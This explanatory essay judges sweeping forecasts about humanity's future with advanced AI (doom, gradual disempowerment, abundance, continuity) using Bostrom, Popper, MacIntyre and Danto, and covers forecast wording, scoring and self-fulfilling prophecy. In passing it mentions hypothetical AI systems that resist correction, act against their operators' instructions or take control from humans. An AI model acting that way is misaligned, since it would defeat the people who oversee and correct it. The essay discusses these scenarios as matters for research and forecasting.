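# Judging sweeping long-range forecasts about humanity's future with advanced AI

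## Stating the claim so that it can be judged

Forecasts about humanity's future with advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are claims about what will happen to people in general once machines can do most of the mental work that people do. Most of these forecasts involve artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or beats skilled people across most mental work, or superintelligence, which is AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all mental tasks. Some researchers expect such machines to kill everyone. Others expect a slow loss of human control, lasting prosperity, or a long period in which AI changes life about as gradually as electricity did.

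A forecast is sweeping when it concerns the fate of humanity as a whole, reaches at least decades ahead, and allows few or no exceptions. Whether such a forecast can be justified is only partly a technical question. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) trace much of the disagreement among experts to differing assumptions about history and technological change. They note that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the most cited researchers in the field, has attributed his own worry about AI to being "mildly depressed".

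### Four forecasts and a map of outcomes

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, made the bluntest forecast of doom in the title of their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. BroBible's *Scientists Warn ‘Everyone, Everywhere’ Will Die Once Artificial Superintelligence Is Developed* quotes the book's central sentence: if any group builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die".

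In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a slower loss that does not require AI to rebel. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well largely because these systems cannot run without people. As AI takes over the work, that dependence disappears, and organisations that keep humans in charge lose out to those that don't. They conclude that this "could lead to an effectively irreversible loss of human influence". *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the genre, sets their account beside another account of gradual loss, by Kasirzadeh, in which AI instead wears down economic and political systems until they become liable to collapse.

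Elon Musk, the best-known forecaster of abundance, told reporters at the White House in September 2026 that "by FAR the most likely outcome" was an age of abundance with a "universal high income" (Kanchwala, *'Most Likely Outcome Is An Age Of Abundance'*, 2026).

The usual reference for continuity is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, and they expect AI to have large effects that take decades to arrive. Fisher and Severini point out that whether AI will transform society comes before whether the transformation will help or harm, and that public debate routinely skips this first question. People who predict doom and people who predict abundance both assume a transformation, so they can argue with each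 other without discussing the pace of change, on which Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with both.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, sorts humanity's possible futures into four families. In extinction, the species dies out and leaves no successor; he considers this over a span of about a hundred thousand years. In recurrent collapse, global civilisations rise and fall in an unending cycle. On a plateau, technology levels off near or somewhat above today's level, and people go on living recognisably human lives. In posthumanity, technology or wealth radically changes the human condition. A population above a trillion, a life expectancy above 500 years, or any change of comparable size would qualify, though Bostrom concedes that this definition is vague and arbitrary.

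The map ranks futures by survival and technological level but leaves out who is in charge, which matters for AI. Kulveit and colleagues describe a world of "relative disempowerment", in which people stay rich in absolute terms while nearly all economic activity comes to serve machines. If that world were rich enough and different enough from ours, it would count as posthumanity, alongside Musk's. Bostrom has a separate concept for it, existential catastrophe (he writes "disaster"), which covers extinction and any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

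The probability of each outcome also depends on how long a period the forecast covers. Suppose each round of collapse and recovery carries a 5% chance of ending the cycle for good, through extinction or through a breakthrough. The chance that the cycle is still running after *n* rounds is 0.95 to the power *n*, which is about 8% after fifty. Bostrom argues that the cycle is certain to end eventually unless the chance of breaking out shrinks towards zero fast enough. He thinks a plateau is more likely to last, but it too becomes less probable as the period grows. A forecast that life will carry on much as it does now may therefore be likely to hold for ten years but unlikely to hold for ten thousand.

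### The six parts of a forecast

A forecast that other people can judge has six parts: the people it covers, the outcome, the condition the outcome depends on, the period, the strength of the claim, and the observation that would settle it. Most public forecasts about AI lack at least two of these parts.

"Humanity" can mean every living person or the species. In Bostrom's example, a pandemic kills 95% of the population, but a few groups isolate themselves in time, so the species survives and could recover. The predicted outcome needs to be defined too. A forecast that humans will "lose control" could mean relative disempowerment, in which people may live better than they do today but have no say in where the economy goes. It could also mean what Kulveit and colleagues call absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to afford food and energy.

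People can easily drop a forecast's conditions when they repeat it. Yudkowsky and Soares forecast that everyone will die if somebody builds a superintelligence with roughly current methods, so a world that never built one would leave their forecast untested. A reviewer for Lawfare likewise reads them as focusing on what follows if engineers succeed. Musk made a related forecast, that money will cease to matter, and in July 2026 the investor Vinod Khosla added a condition Musk had left out. Khosla said it would hold in 2036 "only if the politics permits this great abundance", as Lichtenberg reported in *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked* (2026). The continuity forecast now has a condition too. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defends it "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as AI that improves itself.

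Similar probabilities can mean quite different things when they cover different periods. Among the estimates Bostrom collects, the philosopher John Leslie put the chance that humanity fails to survive the next five centuries at 30%, and the astronomer Martin Rees gave humanity no better than even odds of surviving the twenty-first century. Bostrom himself suggested that it would be misguided to put the probability of existential disaster of any kind, with no time limit, below 25%. Spread evenly, Leslie's 30% comes to about 7% a century, roughly a seventh of Rees's figure. However, a longer period does not always make forecasting harder. Bostrom gives the example of a traveller whose position is hard to predict after one hour but who will predictably have reached her destination after five.

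The strength of a forecast depends on whether it says "will", "probably" or "could". AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) gives the book's thesis as a claim about the "default outcome" of building superhuman AI, which is weaker than "will" because people can depart from a default. Fisher and Severini find the same split among those who expect AI to transform society, with a "strong" camp that thinks the transformation is inevitable and a "weak" camp that thinks it is likely. "Could" is weaker again, and a forecast that uses it can hardly be wrong, because even a one-in-a-thousand chance would make it true. Kulveit and colleagues claim more than that in places, writing that if societal systems drift far enough from human interests, people would "likely" end up disempowered. But "likely" applies only to the last step of their argument, and they use "could"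 for the argument as a whole.

Finally, the claim should specify what observation would settle it. Human extinction would be a clear event, although no one would survive to record it. A gradual loss of human influence is harder to identify. Kulveit and colleagues offer at least one indicator, the share of the US economy that goes to pay for labour, which they put at around 60% for over a century. They expect it to drift towards zero as AI takes over, but they don't specify the level at which human influence would count as lost.

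| | Yudkowsky and Soares | Kulveit and colleagues | Musk | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People covered | Everyone on Earth | Humanity at large | Everyone | Society in general |
| Outcome | Death | Permanent loss of influence | High income, better medical care | Large but slow change |
| Condition | Someone builds superintelligence by roughly current methods | AI displaces human labour and thought | Advanced AI | No discontinuity (added in 2026) |
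| Period | None in the central sentence | None | None | Decades |
| Strength | "Will" | "Could" | "By far the most likely" | Stated flatly |
| What would settle it | Clear | Partly measurable | Unstated | Mostly unstated |

### Wording that nobody can check

Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grant-making organisation then called Open Philanthropy, wanted to know how accurate forecasts made ten or more years ahead have been. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Muehlhauser reported that much of the difficulty lay in how the forecasts were worded. Some old forecasts were clear enough to check by looking up the outcome. A 1972 forecast predicted a carbon dioxide concentration of 380 parts per million by 2000, a 1975 forecast predicted that a named satellite system would relay data at gigabit rates by 2000, and a 1980 forecast predicted that world population would rise from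 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000.

Four of the forecasts from 1964 have dates but are still too vague to judge. "Reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but it is unclear how accurate a forecast must be to count as reliable. A central data store "with wide access" would be running between 1971 and 1991. Muehlhauser observes that the growth of the internet makes this true in different decades, depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people. "General immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases would be available in 2000, which might mean one universal vaccine or several widely used ones. Automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", and Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would count.

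Even a precise forecast can be hard to check. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000 at about 232 million. The researchers who tried to check it found two sources that disagreed, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over. Appointing a human judge could in principle make almost any vague forecast checkable, but Muehlhauser thinks the cost is often prohibitive.

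Every camp has made forecasts about AI that are too vague to judge. On a podcast of December 2026, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, placed humanity "on the eve of the singularity", roughly the point at which AI advances beyond human control and comprehension. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, notes that the singularity has no agreed measurable threshold and no set date. Yudkowsky and Soares, on their book's website in *Isn’t this AI stuff just science fiction?*, say that "it's definitely going to get weird for humanity". Narayanan, on a slide about the role of labour in *AI as Normal Technology*, sums up the continuity view as "Everything will change yet mostly stay the same". Almost any future labour market would fit that description, though the essay behind the slide has more detail. Kanchwala cites a better forecast by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimates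 that AI will lift the economy by only about 1 percent by 2035. This forecast gives an amount and a date, so it could be shown to be badly wrong.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge part of the problem in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, where they write that the concept of AGI is so imprecise that people may not know whether it has been built even after the event. They also limit their own forecast, saying "We do not know" what comes after the world they describe. But they call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction". Later events can't refute a recommendation, so a reader has to separate the two before scoring anything.

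The remedy is to rewrite. Take "AI will end humanity" and try three statements of decreasing reach.

*Whenever anyone builds a superintelligence, by any method, every human being will die as a result.* No superintelligence has been built, so past cases cannot support this claim. Supporting it would take a theory that holds for every possible design, including designs nobody has thought of yet. One superintelligence that left people alive would refute it. Yudkowsky and Soares make a narrower claim, about superintelligence built with methods like today's.

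*If a company builds a superintelligence with roughly today's training methods before 2050, and no government has required outside testing, humans will more likely than not lose control of it for good.* Stated this way, the claim can be judged partly by experiments on existing systems. These can test whether training reliably gives a model the goals its developers intended, whether testers notice when it doesn't, and whether their success rate rises or falls as models improve. The results don't settle the claim, because a superintelligence may differ from the systems tested, but they can reasonably make someone more or less confident in it.

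*There is a 5% chance that by the end of 2035 an AI system acting against its operators' instructions will have caused at least a million deaths.* Incident records, security tests and the history of industrial disasters all provide evidence relevant to this forecast, and on 1 January 2036 people can check whether the event happened. The drawback is that strong evidence for the forecast would lend only modest support to the claim about control and very little to the claim that everyone dies, since a million deaths would leave billions of people alive.

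### The precautions behind a number

Even a well-worded risk estimate is hard to interpret unless the forecaster states what precautions it assumes. Suppose a forecaster thinks that superintelligence would bring a 20% chance of existential catastrophe if nobody took special precautions, and a 5% chance if governments adopted a strict testing regime, which she considers 60% likely. Asked for "the risk from AI", she could honestly answer 20%, 5%, or 11% (0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 20%). Two people who give figures of 20% and 5% may therefore hold the same beliefs and differ only in the precautions they assume.

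The choice matters most when someone uses the figure to argue about precautions. If astronomers were confident that they could deflect any large asteroid they found, the chance of an asteroid wiping out humanity would be close to zero. Cancelling the deflection programme on that ground would be a mistake, because the low figure depends on the programme.

Climate scientists have a workable answer, which is to state a forecast's assumptions so that even readers who disagree with the numbers know what they refer to. Bostrom describes how the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated warming by the end of the century on the assumption that nobody tries to limit it. Its best estimates ranged from 1.8°C to 4.0°C across six scenarios.

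AI has no equally clear baseline. A factory can burn coal without considering the climate, but a company that wants to sell an AI system has to make it do roughly what customers ask, and some of that work is safety work. Nobody therefore expects to see a world of "AI with no precautions". The best a forecaster can do is name the precautions one by one. Yudkowsky and Soares do a version of this when they specify current techniques and the present understanding of AI. Altman came close on the same podcast when he spoke of pushing the button on "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement, AI that improves itself) and of needing limits on how fast that goes. He said his confidence that nothing would go wrong for people was "not super-high", so he specified the scenario fairly well but gave no definite probability.

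### Probabilities and scores

A subjective probability is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly a person expects an outcome. It is more precise than words like "possibly" and "likely", which Muehlhauser notes can stand for very different degrees of confidence.

Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate the chance that a country's governing party will lose its majority at the next election. In 40 earlier elections in similar countries, the governing party lost its majority 16 times. Those 40 elections are the reference class, the set of past cases that the forecaster treats as similar, and the base rate is 16 in 40, or 40%. But if the next election falls in a recession, the forecaster could count only the ten earlier elections held in recessions. The governing party lost its majority in seven of those, which gives a base rate of 70%. Both figures are correct counts, so the forecaster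 has to decide which past elections resemble this one.

Suppose she gives a probability of 0.7 in each of ten such elections, and the governing party loses its majority in seven of them. She is well calibrated, which means that her stated probabilities match how often the outcomes happen. The Brier score measures her accuracy. It is the average of the squared differences between each probability and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. She scores 0.09 on each of the seven losses and 0.49 on each of the other three elections, for an average of 0.21. Somebody who answered 0.5 every time would score 0.25. Somebody who answered 1 every time would score 0.30, despite being right seven times out of ten, because squaring gives large errors much more weight. A better-informed rival who gave 0.9 to the seven losses and 0.1 to the other three would score 0.01.

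Forecasters can also score well by answering easy questions. Muehlhauser notes that anyone can look perfectly calibrated by giving a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads. He therefore wants forecasts compared with a simple method, such as extending the existing trend or guessing at random among the possible answers, but he found that most long-range forecasting exercises don't allow such a comparison.

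A forecaster's 10% estimates are well calibrated if about one in ten of the events happen. This can't be checked for human extinction, which can happen only once and would leave nobody to score the forecast. Someone who gives it a 10% chance can demonstrate calibration only on other questions, and how far that skill carries over is a matter of judgement.

### What "justified" can mean

People who ask whether a sweeping forecast is justified may be asking any of three questions. One is whether the evidence supports it, meaning that the available observations and arguments make the outcome about as probable as the forecaster claims. Support in this sense is a relation between the claim and the evidence, so it doesn't depend on who believes the claim.

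They may mean that it is reasonable for a particular person to believe. That is a more forgiving test, because careful people with different experience and different trust in the same arguments can reach different probabilities. It still rules out some beliefs. For example, if two people have the same mixed evidence, and one is certain of doom while the other is certain of abundance, they cannot both be judging it well. Bostrom argues that predictability is a matter of degree, and that even where nobody can pick out the one future that will happen, there can be grounds for criticising some sets of probabilities as "less rationally defensible" than others.

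Or they may mean that the forecast is good enough to justify imposing burdens on others. An engineer who thinks there is a 10% chance of catastrophe may quit her job over it without having to prove her estimate to anyone. But if she asks a government to ban the technology, the ban would burden people who put the chance at one in a thousand, and patients who might have had a cure sooner. They can fairly ask for reasons that don't rely on her hunches.

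Passing one of these tests does not guarantee passing another. A weakly supported forecast can justify a minor precaution, while a well-supported one may not justify a drastic measure if a milder one would work as well. Forecasts of abundance and continuity must pass the same tests, even though they sound less alarming. A government that leaves AI alone because it expects slow, manageable change is also acting on a forecast, and if that forecast is wrong, people who never accepted it will suffer the consequences.

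## Asking whether history can be predicted at all

Some philosophers hold that a forecast about the course of human history can't be justified, even if it is worded carefully enough to be judged. Karl Popper, an Austrian-born philosopher of science, gave the best-known argument for this. He directed it against historicism, his name for the view that history follows laws that people can use to predict its course. Marxism was his main example. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he was briefly a Marxist himself in 1919 and turned to political philosophy after Germany annexed Austria in 1938.

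### Popper's argument from future knowledge

In the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, Popper compresses the argument into five steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore there can be no theoretical history, meaning a science of society that predicts as theoretical physics does.
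5. Therefore historicists are attempting something impossible.

Few critics dispute the first step. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, illustrates it with Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation from population growth and limited resources. Malthus reasoned from the best science of his day but could not have known what people would later learn about growing food and limiting births.

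Popper's conclusion is narrower than his third step suggests. He says the argument refutes historical prediction only "to the extent" that the growth of knowledge may influence the events in question, so it does not rule out forecasting next century's eclipses. It still largely applies to forecasts about AI, because the machines they concern will be products of new knowledge.

The argument depends almost entirely on its second step. Popper thought this step convincing on its own, since "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow", but he also claimed to have a logical proof. *Can we predict the future course of history?*, by naimisha_forest, quotes him as saying that no scientific predictor, "whether a human scientist or a calculating machine", can predict its own future results by scientific methods. The proof appeared in *The Open Universe* (1982), where Popper credits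 the technique to a personal communication from Alan Turing in about 1950.

Suppose engineers ask a computer to predict on Monday what it will print on Tuesday. It would have to simulate everything it will do in the meantime, including the simulation itself, and it can't do that faster than it actually runs. The engineers could also program it to print the opposite of whatever it predicts, which would make every prediction false. Popper extends this result to societies, arguing that if no predictor can work out its own future results, a society of scientists can't work out its own future science either.

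The biologist John Maynard Smith, who reviewed the book for the London Review of Books in 1983, found it reasonable that no calculator can predict its own future "with certainty". That qualification is important for AI forecasts because most of them don't need certainty.

### Predicting a discovery without making it

The proof concerns a predictor's own results, so people can still predict what others will find out. A fast computer can run a slow computer's program and get the answer first. A teacher can predict what a pupil will work out about triangles next week. But no one can predict a discovery that is new to everyone, at least if the prediction has to include its content. The moral philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gives the example of the wheel in *After Virtue* (1981). Anyone in the Stone Age who predicted its invention would have had to explain what a wheel was, and so would have invented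 it.

But people can often predict that a discovery will come without knowing its content. David Gordon, in Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History*, mentions people at the start of the twentieth century who predicted television with no idea how to build one. Likewise, someone can forecast that machines will do most office work by 2040 without knowing how to build them. The forecast may still be bad, but Popper's proof doesn't show that it is.

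Gordon himself prefers a more direct objection. He argues that Popper defines "future knowledge" as knowledge that nobody has yet, so it follows trivially that nobody has it. Gordon compares this to a professor telling a class that they will get some exam questions wrong because nobody can know answers they don't know. That reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any questions the students can't answer. Likewise, Popper's definition doesn't show that there will be any important discoveries that people today can't foresee.

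There will almost certainly be more discoveries that nobody expects, and Gordon says he would bet on it. The reason for thinking so is empirical rather than logical, since the past is full of such discoveries. Popper's case therefore relies on the prediction that the growth of knowledge will keep producing surprises. If that prediction is reasonable, other equally general predictions are, in principle, reasonable too.

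Gordon also points out that people can be ignorant of some future developments and still know others. Even if nobody can know the whole course of history, he argues, somebody can know that capitalism is doomed. He leaves the Popperian answer as an exercise. Presumably it is that some unforeseen discovery might rescue capitalism, which is close to how McDonough puts Popper's basic idea. This answer is correct, but "might" is a weak word here too, since an unforeseen discovery might also overturn the forecast that people will still eat bread in 2040. To seriously weaken a forecast, a critic has to show that such a discovery is reasonably likely, and logic alone can't show that.

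### MacIntyre's other sources of unpredictability

MacIntyre finds four sources of unpredictability in human affairs. The first is new concepts, such as the wheel. The second is choice. A person who hasn't yet decided between two options can't predict which she will take, and so can't predict whatever depends on her decision. An observer may be able to predict her decision, but the observer also has undecided choices, and some of them may affect her. This is a practical difficulty for AI forecasters, who often run the companies or advise the governments whose decisions will shape the result.

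MacIntyre's third source of unpredictability is strategy. People in conflict try to predict their opponents while staying unpredictable themselves, so they conceal information. They may also be playing several games at once. A company's statement about how soon it will build AGI, for example, may be a sincere estimate, a pitch to investors and a warning to rivals. The fourth source is accident, and his example is Napoleon's cold at Waterloo.

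MacIntyre thought some of social life is predictable. People keep to timetables, and statistical patterns can persist even when nobody can explain them. A demographer can forecast next year's deaths in a large country quite accurately without knowing who will die. MacIntyre's four sources of unpredictability mostly prevent people from predicting particular events and the paths that lead to them.

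Forecasters of doom argue that a superintelligence would defeat humanity by means nobody can specify, just as a spectator who can't predict any of a chess grandmaster's moves can still predict that the grandmaster will beat a beginner. The comparison shows that an outcome can be easier to predict than the route to it. However, the spectator's confidence comes from thousands of earlier games between strong and weak players. Nobody has a comparable record for superintelligence, so these forecasters need other grounds for claiming that there would be a contest at all, and that it would be so one-sided.

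### A single history and its trends

In a separate objection, Popper argues that nobody can test a universal law on a single process, and human history has happened only once. Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism* reproduces the passage, in which he says that even the closest study of one caterpillar would not reveal that it will become a butterfly.

The example also suggests how forecasters might get around the problem. Anyone who has watched other caterpillars become butterflies can easily predict that this one will too. Human history as a whole has nothing comparable to learn from, but parts of it do, including other technologies, collapsed states and species that met stronger competitors. Whether these cases resemble the arrival of advanced AI closely enough is debatable, and the answer depends on evidence.

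Popper also accepts that a unique process can obey ordinary causal laws. He explains why a thread broke by combining a law, that threads of this kind can bear only one pound, with the fact that somebody hung two pounds on this one. Even if this thread is unique, the law comes from testing others. The forecast by Yudkowsky and Soares has the same form, with superintelligence built by current methods as the weight and human extinction as the break. Its weak point is the law, which nobody has tested on an actual superintelligence, so they have to derive it from theory and the behaviour of weaker systems.

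Forecasters who have no law to rely on often extend a trend. Popper thought that confusing the two was the central mistake of historicism. A law holds everywhere and always, whereas a trend lasts only as long as the conditions that produce it. Marx observed a trend towards accumulating the means of production, but Popper replied that nobody should expect it to persist in a rapidly shrinking population. He granted that "explained trends do exist". He advised looking for the conditions that sustain a trend and then trying hard to imagine how they could end.

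Popper's advice is useful against every kind of AI forecast. Someone who expects AI to keep improving at its present rate has to consider whether the supply of money, chips and electricity will keep growing too. People who expect ordinary life to continue are also extending trends, such as labour's steady share of US income. Kulveit and colleagues in effect follow Popper's advice when they trace that share to the need for human workers, a condition that AI could end.

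### Forecasts that change what they forecast

People can read forecasts about themselves and respond. Popper called this the "Oedipus effect", after the king whose family fulfilled a prophecy by trying to escape it. According to *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), the sociologist Robert Merton coined the more familiar term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 and illustrated it with a bank that fails because depositors believe it will.

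Other forecasts prevent what they predict. McDonough argues that Marx undermined his own theory in this way, since capitalists could read his account of capitalism's weaknesses and correct them. *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026) gives an example from zoology. Decades ago, many scientists expected the snow leopard to go extinct soon. Governments and conservation groups responded, and in 2017 the International Union for Conservation of Nature declared the species no longer endangered.

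The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that a public forecast about human behaviour could be reliable even if people react to it. A forecaster who knows how people will react to each possible forecast can look for one that will come true after they have reacted. If *R(p)* is the value that results when she publishes the forecast *p*, she needs a *p* for which *R(p) = p*. By a theorem of the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, at least one exists if the quantity has a lower and an upper limit and *R* is continuous between them, meaning that a small change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the result.

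In an invented example, the risk of an AI catastrophe is 30% if nobody worries, and each percentage point in the published forecast *p* prompts enough precautions to reduce the risk by half a point, so *R(p) = 30% − p/2*. Publishing a forecast of 30% lowers the risk to 15%, which makes the forecast wrong. A forecast of 20% is correct because publishing it lowers the risk to exactly 20%.

Now suppose that governments ignore any forecast below 25% but ban the most dangerous systems if the forecast is 25% or higher, and that the ban cuts the risk from 30% to 5%. Any forecast she publishes will then be wrong, because the true risk is 30% if she publishes a number below 25% and 5% if she publishes 25% or more.

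Harel argues that such jumps are common. Shoppers, for instance, respond differently to a price of $40 than to one of $39.99. He also describes reactions that no forecaster could calculate, such as an engineer hearing that an asteroid will strike in 100 days and inventing a way to stop it. Finally, some people may try to make a forecast fail, and they will always succeed if they control the outcome, because the forecaster has to commit to a prediction first.

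In the ban example, the forecaster can easily avoid the problem by publishing both figures, 30% without a ban and 5% with one. No decision about the ban would make either figure wrong. The asteroid case is harder because she can't list a response that nobody has thought of yet.

Hopeful and moderate forecasts can also influence what happens. If people trust a forecast that AI will change life slowly, they may skip the precautions that would have kept the change manageable. Investors who expect abundance may finance the machines it requires. Engineers who believe superintelligence is inevitable may decide that they might as well build it themselves. Popper had felt the influence of a belief in inevitability when he was a Marxist. Masrani's *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives* quotes an interview in which Popper calls Communist doctrine a "trap".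 The doctrine held that socialism was bound to come and that anyone who resisted it shared the blame for the violence of its arrival, so decent people felt obliged to help bring it about.

### Prophecy and technological prediction

Popper approved of social scientists making conditional predictions, which have the form "if *X* happens, *Y* will happen". He objected to unconditional prophecies, which have the form "*Y* will happen". Astronomers can predict eclipses unconditionally, but only because the solar system is "well isolated, stationary, and recurrent", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Little from outside disturbs the solar system and its motions repeat, whereas modern society is neither isolated nor repetitive.

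Popper most valued what he called technological predictions, which tell people what they must do to achieve a result. *The Poverty of Historicism* uses the example of a typhoon. A forecast that a typhoon is coming is a prophecy in Popper's sense, even if it is scientific, because people can only prepare for the storm. A statement that a shelter needs certain supports to withstand a typhoon is a technological prediction, which people can use to build and test a shelter.

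Silcox's *Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity* places speculation about the singularity in a "border zone" between technological prediction and prophecy. Proponents describe the singularity as something engineers will make, which suggests technological prediction. But they also describe it as the point beyond which human reason can't follow, and forecasts about what lies past that point are much closer to prophecy.

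A forecaster can move from technological prediction to prophecy within a paragraph. "Systems trained in this way will resist correction unless developers do the following" is a technological prediction, and engineers can test it on the systems they have. "Superintelligence is coming and will end human history" is a prophecy, and evidence for the technological prediction does not automatically support it.

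### The dispute over AI forecasts

Masrani's 2021 essay is the fullest attempt to use Popper's argument against long-range AI forecasts. It criticizes longtermism, the view that improving the far future is among the most important things people can do now. Longtermists often give priority to preventing an AI catastrophe, and Masrani objects that they can't know enough about the future to do so. He writes that Popper "proved it is impossible to predict the future of humanity". He accepts that the sun will not explode tomorrow but counts "we will have AGI in the next 50 years" among "completely nonsensical predictions".

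Critics influenced by the physicist David Deutsch argue along similar lines. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch distinguishes between predictions, which follow from good explanations, and prophecies, which are claims about what nobody can know yet. He adds that prophecy tends towards pessimism, because people can foresee problems more easily than solutions that nobody has invented yet.

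Max Daniel, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, replied to an earlier essay in Masrani's series, and Masrani summarises the replies. Daniel's main example is climate change. The harm warming does by 2100 will depend on future batteries, reactors and politics, which are all unpredictable in Popper's sense, but nobody concludes from this that governments should ignore the climate. Daniel infers that Popper's argument may hold for some technical meaning of "predict" but not for the everyday meaning that matters for decisions. He thinks AI may be harder to forecast than the climate, but that the two differ "in degree, not in kind". He also asks why the conditional predictions that Popper allowed aren't enough for longtermists.

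Masrani answers that climate forecasts and AI forecasts differ in kind, because the former rest on laws and the latter on trends. The greenhouse effect will still operate in 2100, but nothing guarantees that computing power will keep getting cheaper. He compares people who extend such trends indefinitely to a parent whose child is one foot tall at age one and two feet tall at age two, and who therefore expects the child to be fifty feet tall at age fifty.

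This is a fair warning, but the contrast with climate science is weaker than Masrani's argument requires. The laws of physics determine roughly how much warming a given quantity of emissions will cause, but not how much people will emit, which is why the climate panel needed several scenarios. Masrani comes close to conceding this in an appendix, where he draws on the forecaster Nate Silver to argue that many climate predictions for eighty or a hundred years ahead are practically meaningless. If so, either climate policy has no basis, which Masrani gives no reason to believe, or people can reasonably act on forecasts that fall well short of Popper's standard.

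The other main reply is that Popper's proof, even if sound, shows only that a predictor can't calculate its own future results with certainty, which still allows for probabilities. Someone about to toss a coin can't know how it will land, but she can properly assign heads a probability of one half. Masrani anticipates this reply and describes the method behind probabilities for humanity's future as "bayesian statistics, minus the data". His complaint has some force, since the coin's probability comes from a long record of tosses. But people can gather more evidence, and having little of it doesn't make every probability for humanity's future equally arbitrary.

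Perone (2017) makes a more modest criticism that these replies do not refute. He sees a revival of historicism in writing about the singularity, but he says he objects only to the scientific status that some people claim for the predictions, not to the predictions themselves. A forecaster who presents a personal judgement as a scientific result encourages readers to trust it more than they should.

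### Doom, survival and continuity under one standard

Popper's argument affects five of the six parts of a forecast, and strength most of all. If unforeseen discoveries could change an outcome, saying it "will" happen is very hard to defend, and saying it "probably" will is much easier. The argument also counts against forecasts that leave out their conditions, which Popper called prophecies. The period matters because more discoveries will happen in a century than in a decade. A detailed outcome is harder to predict than a broad one, as in the chess game. Forecasts about all of humanity are also harder to support because there is no second humanity to compare. The argument doesn't affect the sixth part, the observation that would settle the claim, because a forecast can be easy to check and still have nothing to support it.

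Yudkowsky and Soares therefore have a partial defence. By specifying current techniques, they set aside future discoveries about quite different ways to build AI. But they still say what "will" happen, even though that could depend on what people learn about controlling such systems before anyone builds a superintelligence.

The continuity forecast is just as open to this objection, because it assumes that for decades nobody will discover anything that drastically speeds up change. Narayanan's proviso about a future discontinuity protects the forecast by excluding such discoveries. That is legitimate, but readers then need to know how likely a discontinuity is, and the forecast doesn't include an estimate. Masrani's dismissal of AGI within fifty years also depends on a claim about future knowledge if he means that people should plan as though AGI won't arrive.

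Forecasts of survival and abundance are no more secure, because unforeseen knowledge creates dangers as well as solutions. Experts in 1900 could not have foreseen either nuclear weapons or antibiotics. Deutsch points out that people underrate solutions they haven't thought of, but we can't tell from Popper's argument which kind of discovery will come first.

With no time limit, survival is harder to forecast than extinction. No later discovery could reverse extinction, so a forecast of permanent survival has to hold through every discovery anyone ever makes, whereas a forecast of eventual extinction needs only one fatal event. If both forecasts have a deadline, such as 2050, most of this difference disappears, and each forecaster has to show that the outcome would follow from most of the discoveries people could plausibly make by then.

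## Checking whether the forecast rests on a story

A forecaster who gives a probability and a deadline has answered much of Popper's case, but she may have taken the probability from a story. Many forecasts about humanity belong to a grand narrative, a story that gives all of history one direction and one meaning. Kuukkanen, in *Philosophy of History and Historiography*, lists older examples, including Hegel's story of growing freedom, Vico's of recurring cycles and Spengler's of Western decline. A forecast that resembles one of these may still be right, but a good plot can make it feel well supported when there is little evidence for it.

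### Describing events by what came later

The American philosopher Arthur Danto argued in the 1960s that anyone who tells the story of all history claims knowledge that nobody can have. His best-known example is the sentence "The Thirty Years War began in 1618". It describes what happened when Protestant nobles in Prague threw Catholic officials out of a window, but nobody could have known it was true at the time, because nobody knew how long the war would last. Danto called sentences like this, which describe an event by referring to a later one, narrative sentences.

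Danto also imagined an Ideal Chronicler who knows everything that happens at the moment it happens and writes it all down. The Chronicler could record Isaac Newton's birth only as one more birth. Historians have far less information, but they can say why that birth mattered because they live later. Danto applied the same reasoning to history as a whole. To say what an event meant in the complete story, someone would have to know how the story ended, and so would have to look back from after the end. People who are still inside history are, in a phrase that *What did Danto show?* quotes, "temporally provincial with regard to the future".

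Some common descriptions of AI are narrative sentences about things that haven't happened yet. Someone who calls a machine "the last invention" is claiming that people will never invent anything important after it. The phrase goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. The slogan omits this condition and turns a claim about what people would need to invent into one about what they will invent. Calling this "the century that decided everything" also assumes something about the future, that no later century will undo what this one does.

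The forecast "Everyone will die before 2100" describes one event and gives a date, and someone could believe it without any view of what history means. Danto's argument is therefore much more awkward for people who announce turning points than for people who simply forecast extinction or survival.

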